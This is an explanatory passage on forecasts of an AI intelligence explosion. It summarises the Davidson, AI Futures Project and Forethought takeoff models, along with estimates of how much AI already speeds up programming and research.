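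Nobody knows which case applies. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since they can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. But they also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes extra copies less useful. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents stop helping.

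Erdil and Barnett concluded that a software explosion was unlikely by default. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), a later newsletter from the same organisation, Epoch AI, calls very rapid improvement after AI research is automated "quite plausible", because the known bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent it. The newsletter expresses much less confidence that better AI would quickly produce advanced physical technology, since few people have worked out how hard particular technologies would be to build.

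### Models that put the ceiling in the background

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy measures the distance between an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and one that can do all of them. He guessed that the second would need four OOMs more effective compute to train, and considered anything from one to eight OOMs plausible. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow by about half an OOM a year, so takeoff between them would last eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks raised this to 12 years, and adding the effect of AI on research and the economy lowered it to five. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs brought the median down to about three years.

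Davidson guesses that going from human level to superintelligence would take less than a year, mainly because human-level AI would multiply research effort more than tenfold when software was already doubling about once a year. The guess assumes there is enough room above human level to reach superintelligence, but it doesn't depend on an estimate of how much room there is.

The AI Futures Model, which the non-profit AI Futures Project released in December 2025, covers AI progress from automated coding to superintelligence and allows an AI company's computing power to grow during that time. The AI Futures Project thinks an intelligence explosion would come mainly from better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste produces more progress per experiment, so it helps even when computing power is scarce.

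The model has a limit on intelligence, which AI approaches at the end of a simulation, but its creators found that the limit usually had little effect on the time to superintelligence. This is partly because they define superintelligence as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above a typical professional, on virtually all cognitive tasks. In most simulations, AI reaches that level before the limit slows it down much. The limit matters more for forecasts of AI's final level of ability.

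With one modeller's median inputs, improvements in research taste alone were not enough for acceleration, since each doubling of the research speed-up took 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. The uncertainty was about how quickly taste improves and how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which is the same kind of uncertainty as there is about r in Forethought's model.

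In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts to include the time needed to train each new model. This made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible.

### How much AI already speeds up research

Forethought's model starts with full automation, but AI companies already use AI for much of their research, which gives some evidence about the initial speed-up. The AI Futures Project collected estimates of how much faster AI makes programmers. The evaluation group METR measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though it thought the figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated a speed-up of 4 times on average. Greenblatt's private estimate for all the labour in AI research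 was 1.7 times.

Kokotajlo estimates that AI now speeds up programming by a factor of 2, and that the gain above 1 doubles every five months. He expects AI to be able to replace all of a company's programmers when the speed-up reaches about 20. At his rate, this would take 21 months from August 2026, until about May 2028. Starting from METR's lowest estimate of today's speed-up would move the date back by about two years, to about spring 2030.

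Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had already moved his median forecast for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for programming. The milestone doesn't require AI to choose good research projects, so an explosion could still be some way off at that point.

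There is less evidence about research taste. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose answers the testers could check. These results led a modeller at the AI Futures Project to expect taste to improve slightly faster. But the value of a research direction often becomes clear only after months of work, so a test with checkable answers may not measure how well a model judges research directions.

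Forethought also tested a version of its model in which AI's contribution grows gradually over five years instead of arriving all at once. The chance of ten years of progress within one year rose from about 18% to 32%. But this version also started further from the ceiling (a median of 14 OOMs below it) and had a median r of 1.7, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradual automation.

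The modellers at the AI Futures Project also adjust their takeoff forecasts for things the model leaves out. Two of the modellers shorten takeoff because AI might speed up chip research and production. One of the two also sets a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for unknown research steps that have to happen in sequence.
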